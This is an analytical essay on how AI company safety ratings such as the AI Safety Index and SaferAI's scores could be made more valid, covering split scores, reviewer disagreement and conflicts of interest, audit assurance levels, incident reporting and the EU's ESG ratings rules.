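Press coverage encourages raters to emphasise rank, because "Meta rises to fourth" is a better headline than "Meta's score rises by 0.22". The Institute doesn't grade on a curve, so one company's rise doesn't have to lower another's grade. But its July 2026 report lists Meta's and xAI's changes in rank among its main findings, and Axios repeated them near the top of its article.

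### Stable indicators or ones that are hard to game

Keeping the same indicators lets a rater compare a company's scores over several years, but it also lets companies learn what the rater rewards. The Institute dropped no indicators for its July 2026 edition and kept most of its survey questions. As a result, the published 2026 survey still names GPT-5 as OpenAI's most capable model, although OpenAI answered about the newer GPT-5.5.

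Changing the indicators can make new scores impossible to compare with old ones, as happened when SaferAI began scoring only frameworks. The Institute faced the same choice when it replaced its two one-off tests of how well models resist attack with repeatable benchmarks. Repeating a benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but companies can prepare for it more easily than for a test they don't know is coming.

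The risk that companies will raise their scores without improving depends on what the rating measures. A developer can raise its score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index only by disclosing more, so a higher score reflects greater transparency if the disclosures are true. But companies that write longer safety frameworks to score better with SaferAI or the Institute's panel may not become safer. Nursing homes could also raise their ratings without improving care, through the figures they reported themselves. The agency that rates them has since started using payroll data for staffing and Medicare claims for some measures of care. No AI rater yet has similar records to check companies' reports against.

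## What would make the ratings more valid and harder to misuse?

Raters could make the easiest improvements on their own by scoring disclosure, practice and outcomes separately, publishing each reviewer's grades without names, and listing reviewers' interests. These changes would make the ratings easier to check, but verifying companies' claims about themselves would still require auditors with access to internal records. The European Union already regulates ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, but its rules exempt nonprofits that publish ratings for free, as the main AI raters do.

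### Splitting the score

A single score lets a company make up for weak practice with good disclosure. A rater could instead publish one score for what a company discloses, one for practices that outsiders have verified, and one for outcomes such as test results and incidents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) sets a precedent by requiring ESG raters to publish separate environmental, social and governance ratings, which they may combine only if they disclose the weights.

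The AI Safety Index publishes six domain grades, but four of the domains mix different kinds of evidence. This is how OpenAI's line for July 2026 might look if the Future of Life Institute reported it in the new way:

| Item | What public data shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | C+ for safety frameworks and B- for information sharing, which average between 2.50 and 2.85 | Grades for four disclosure indicators in other domains |
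| Verified practice | Unknown | Findings from an auditor with internal access |
| Outcomes | Unknown; the C for current harms also covers privacy, watermarking and military use | A separate grade for the benchmarks and incidents |
| Margin of error | Unknown | Each reviewer's grades |
| Reviewers per domain | Unknown | The number for each domain |
| Reviewers' interests | One was a paid expert for Musk's side against OpenAI; another founded a group that OpenAI subpoenaed | Statements from all seven |
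| Evidence collected until | 3 June 2026 | – |

The Institute could fill in the margin of error and the number of reviewers from its own files. It would have to ask reviewers for an extra grade on outcomes, which would take them little time. The entry for verified practice would stay blank for now, but that would still be useful because readers could see that nobody independent had checked.

The main drawback of replacing the overall grade with three scores is a weaker headline, because journalists want one grade per company. A company could also still advertise whichever score was highest. The Institute could keep the overall grade and print the three scores beside it.

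### Showing how far reviewers disagree

The Index has no margin of error because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Institute could publish them under labels such as "Reviewer A". Anyone could then recalculate OpenAI's grade with one reviewer's grades left out, or check whether a reviewer was strict in every domain.

With only seven reviewers, readers might guess who gave which grades even if names were replaced with labels such as "Reviewer A". Publishing only the number of grades in each domain and their spread would protect reviewers better. That would be enough to estimate a rough margin of error, but not to identify a reviewer who grades more strictly than the others.

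The Institute could also ask all seven reviewers to grade every domain. With nine companies and six domains, they would give 378 grades, compared with 216 if four reviewers graded each domain. That would be more work for volunteers, and some would have to grade subjects they know less well.

Adding reviewers would make the scores only modestly more precise. If reviewers' grades typically differ by about two steps, going from four reviewers to seven would reduce the standard error of an overall score from about 0.12 to 0.09. Detecting a change as small as OpenAI's recent fall of 0.03 would take more than 250 reviewers per domain. The main benefit of a margin of error would be to discourage people from reading anything into such changes.

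SaferAI already publishes its reasons for every score. Stelling and colleagues could also estimate how reliable their scores are by having a second person score a tenth of the 780 combinations of company and criterion without seeing the first scores. Two researchers did this for all 480 of their scores of companies' commitments to the White House.

### Stating interests and setting terms for quotation

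Each reviewer could write a conflict statement in a few minutes. It should list paid work, shareholdings, advocacy and lawsuits involving any rated company, up to the day of grading. Under this rule, the Institute would have had to tell readers about Stuart Russell's work for Musk's side. Some experts might decline to join the panel rather than disclose their fees, which would matter because the field is small.

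Raters could also ask anyone who quotes a grade to include its date, the number of companies rated and a link to the method. Under the EU regulation, a rater that authorises a customer to disclose an ESG rating must make sure the rating comes with such a link. An AI rater couldn't enforce this against everyone, because nobody needs permission to report a published grade. But clear terms would make misuse easier to point out, including misuse by the rater. For example, readers could check the Institute's statement that Mistral "scored dead last on safety" against them.

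### Audits with stated levels of assurance

None of these changes would show whether a company follows its safety framework. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

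*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can prove. Its co-authors include Robert Trager, who sits on the Index's panel, and two researchers at SaferAI.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks, with access to several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
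| 2, moderate | Months, with decision records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Secret projects; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | Hidden training runs and systems | Unknown ways of evading the checks; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

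Level 2 audits would improve the ratings the most. The auditor would look at release checklists and decision records and repeat some of the company's tests. That could help settle disputes such as the one over Florida's claim that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o. Brundage and colleagues think such an auditor could conclude, for example, that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

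Auditing all nine companies in the Index would cost about $2.7 million to $5.4 million at level 1 and at least $9 million at level 2. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, so money isn't the main obstacle. Companies would have to give the auditors access, and few have done so. The paper describes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first level 1 audits. In January, it predicted that level 2 audits would become feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

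An accurate audit can also mislead. Auditors might examine a company's main public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might loosen a filter soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies and to withdraw their conclusions when important conditions change. A rater that gave credit for an audit would need to publish the audit's level, scope and date.

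### Who pays, and who sees the findings?

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 crisis. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which registered evaluators would periodically examine AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let companies pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

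That safeguard is too weak alone. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors may still believe a favourable report will bring them more work. They recommend disclosing financial ties, limiting how much income an auditor gets from one client, and making people wait before they move between auditors and audited companies. They also want an oversight board like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, and other ways of paying for audits. A shared fund that assigned auditors to companies would remove much of the pressure to write favourable reports, but somebody would have to make every company contribute.

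Secrecy is harder to solve, because a full report could help thieves steal a model or criminals misuse it. Under the proposal, the board and executives would get the full report, regulators would sometimes get it, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. A company could easily hide an embarrassing finding among the redactions, so a public summary should always give the auditor's overall conclusion and list any access the company refused. Raters could also give no credit for an audit whose conclusion they can't read.

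### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside an AI company could watch decisions as they happen, rather than seeing what the company has prepared for a yearly audit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic's safety framework already commits the company to third-party audits.

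American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, with mixed results. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in its London office, even though dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. People who work beside a company's staff for years can also come to share the staff's view of what is normal. Regular rotation reduces that risk, but each new evaluator has to learn how the company works.

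Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies they assess for their income. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns about a proposal that would require a federal agency to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection. A government may also be in a dispute with a company, as the Pentagon is with Anthropic.

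Congress has several other proposals for outside checks. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that would require third-party audits. Two representatives introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than that bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, but Illinois lawmakers have passed an audit requirement. The Decoder notes that business customers and insurers could also demand audits.

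### Mandatory incident reports

Mandatory incident reporting would give raters better evidence on outcomes and make comparisons fairer to companies that already publish their incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

The reports won't help raters much in their present form. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027 but won't name the companies. The law also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so many of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 might not qualify.

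A rater would need incident reports that name the company, a lower threshold for reporting, and figures on how much each company's models are used. Companies would object that naming them invites lawsuits and discourages staff from looking for problems. A regulator could meet part of that objection by publishing only incident rates per million agent tasks and checking a sample of each company's records for unreported incidents. The inspections would cost the most, but without them a careless company could report almost nothing.

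### The EU's rules for raters

The EU's regulation on ESG ratings has applied since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises the raters directly, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Raters already in business had until 2 November to apply for authorisation (Linklaters, *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*).

The law lets raters choose their method but requires them to publish it, along with its limits, their data sources and their main conflicts of interest. Raters must review their methods every year and keep records that would let someone reproduce a rating. Before rating a company for the first time, they must give it at least two working days' notice so that it can correct factual errors. A similar check might have caught an error in the Index, which listed survey answers under Alibaba although the company did not return the survey.

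The law's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than any the AI raters have adopted. An ESG rater may not sell consulting services, such as helping a company write its sustainability strategy. SaferAI's help with G42's safety framework raises the same concern. An analyst may not help rate a company if they own shares in it or had a business relationship with it in the past year that might cause a conflict. That rule is aimed at people who are too close to a company, so it might not cover an expert hired by the company's opponent in court, though the law's broader general duty to prevent conflicts might.

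The regulation could cover some AI safety ratings. Its definition, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)314*, includes any score for a company's "environmental, social and human rights, or governance factors" that uses an established method and a ranking system. The rater doesn't have to call it an ESG rating. The Index grades governance and harm to users, so a regulator could argue that it fits. A leaderboard like Gray Swan's probably doesn't, because it scores AI models, and the law covers ratings of organisations and financial products.

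The main AI raters are very likely exempt anyway. The regulation exempts individuals, such as Stein-Perlman, who publish ratings non-commercially, and nonprofits that do the same without charging the rated companies or the readers. The exemption matters most for SaferAI, which is based in France. A business outside the EU would be covered if it sold AI governance ratings to European banks.

Extending the full rules to nonprofits would be a mistake. Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, and could hardly have maintained a compliance system and paid supervisory fees. The EU's lighter rules for small raters apply for at most three years. A rated company with a large legal department could also use formal complaints to wear down a critic. OpenAI's subpoenas to small nonprofits show how burdensome legal demands can be.

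The regulation already suggests that exempt nonprofits try to follow its transparency rules voluntarily, which is a better approach. Binding rules make more sense for raters that take money from investors or the companies they rate, because those raters have more to gain from a misleading score and more money to spend on compliance.

### Are rough grades better than none?

Waiting for audits would leave the public with little except companies' own accounts of their safety. Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessments are useful even though outsiders can't verify everything. Detailed scores, such as those SaferAI publishes with suggested improvements, show companies what to fix and give regulators and investors a starting point. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, although the evidence that AI companies have done so is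 thin.

This is a good argument for publishing grades that distinguish Anthropic from Mistral. It is a weaker argument for publishing scores to two decimal places, and it doesn't justify using a rough grade in place of better evidence, such as FAR.AI's tests of how easily attackers can defeat a model's safeguards.

Raters could let companies tie when the gap between their scores is smaller than the margin of error, so that the rankings are no more precise than the evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 points apart, would then almost certainly share fifth place.
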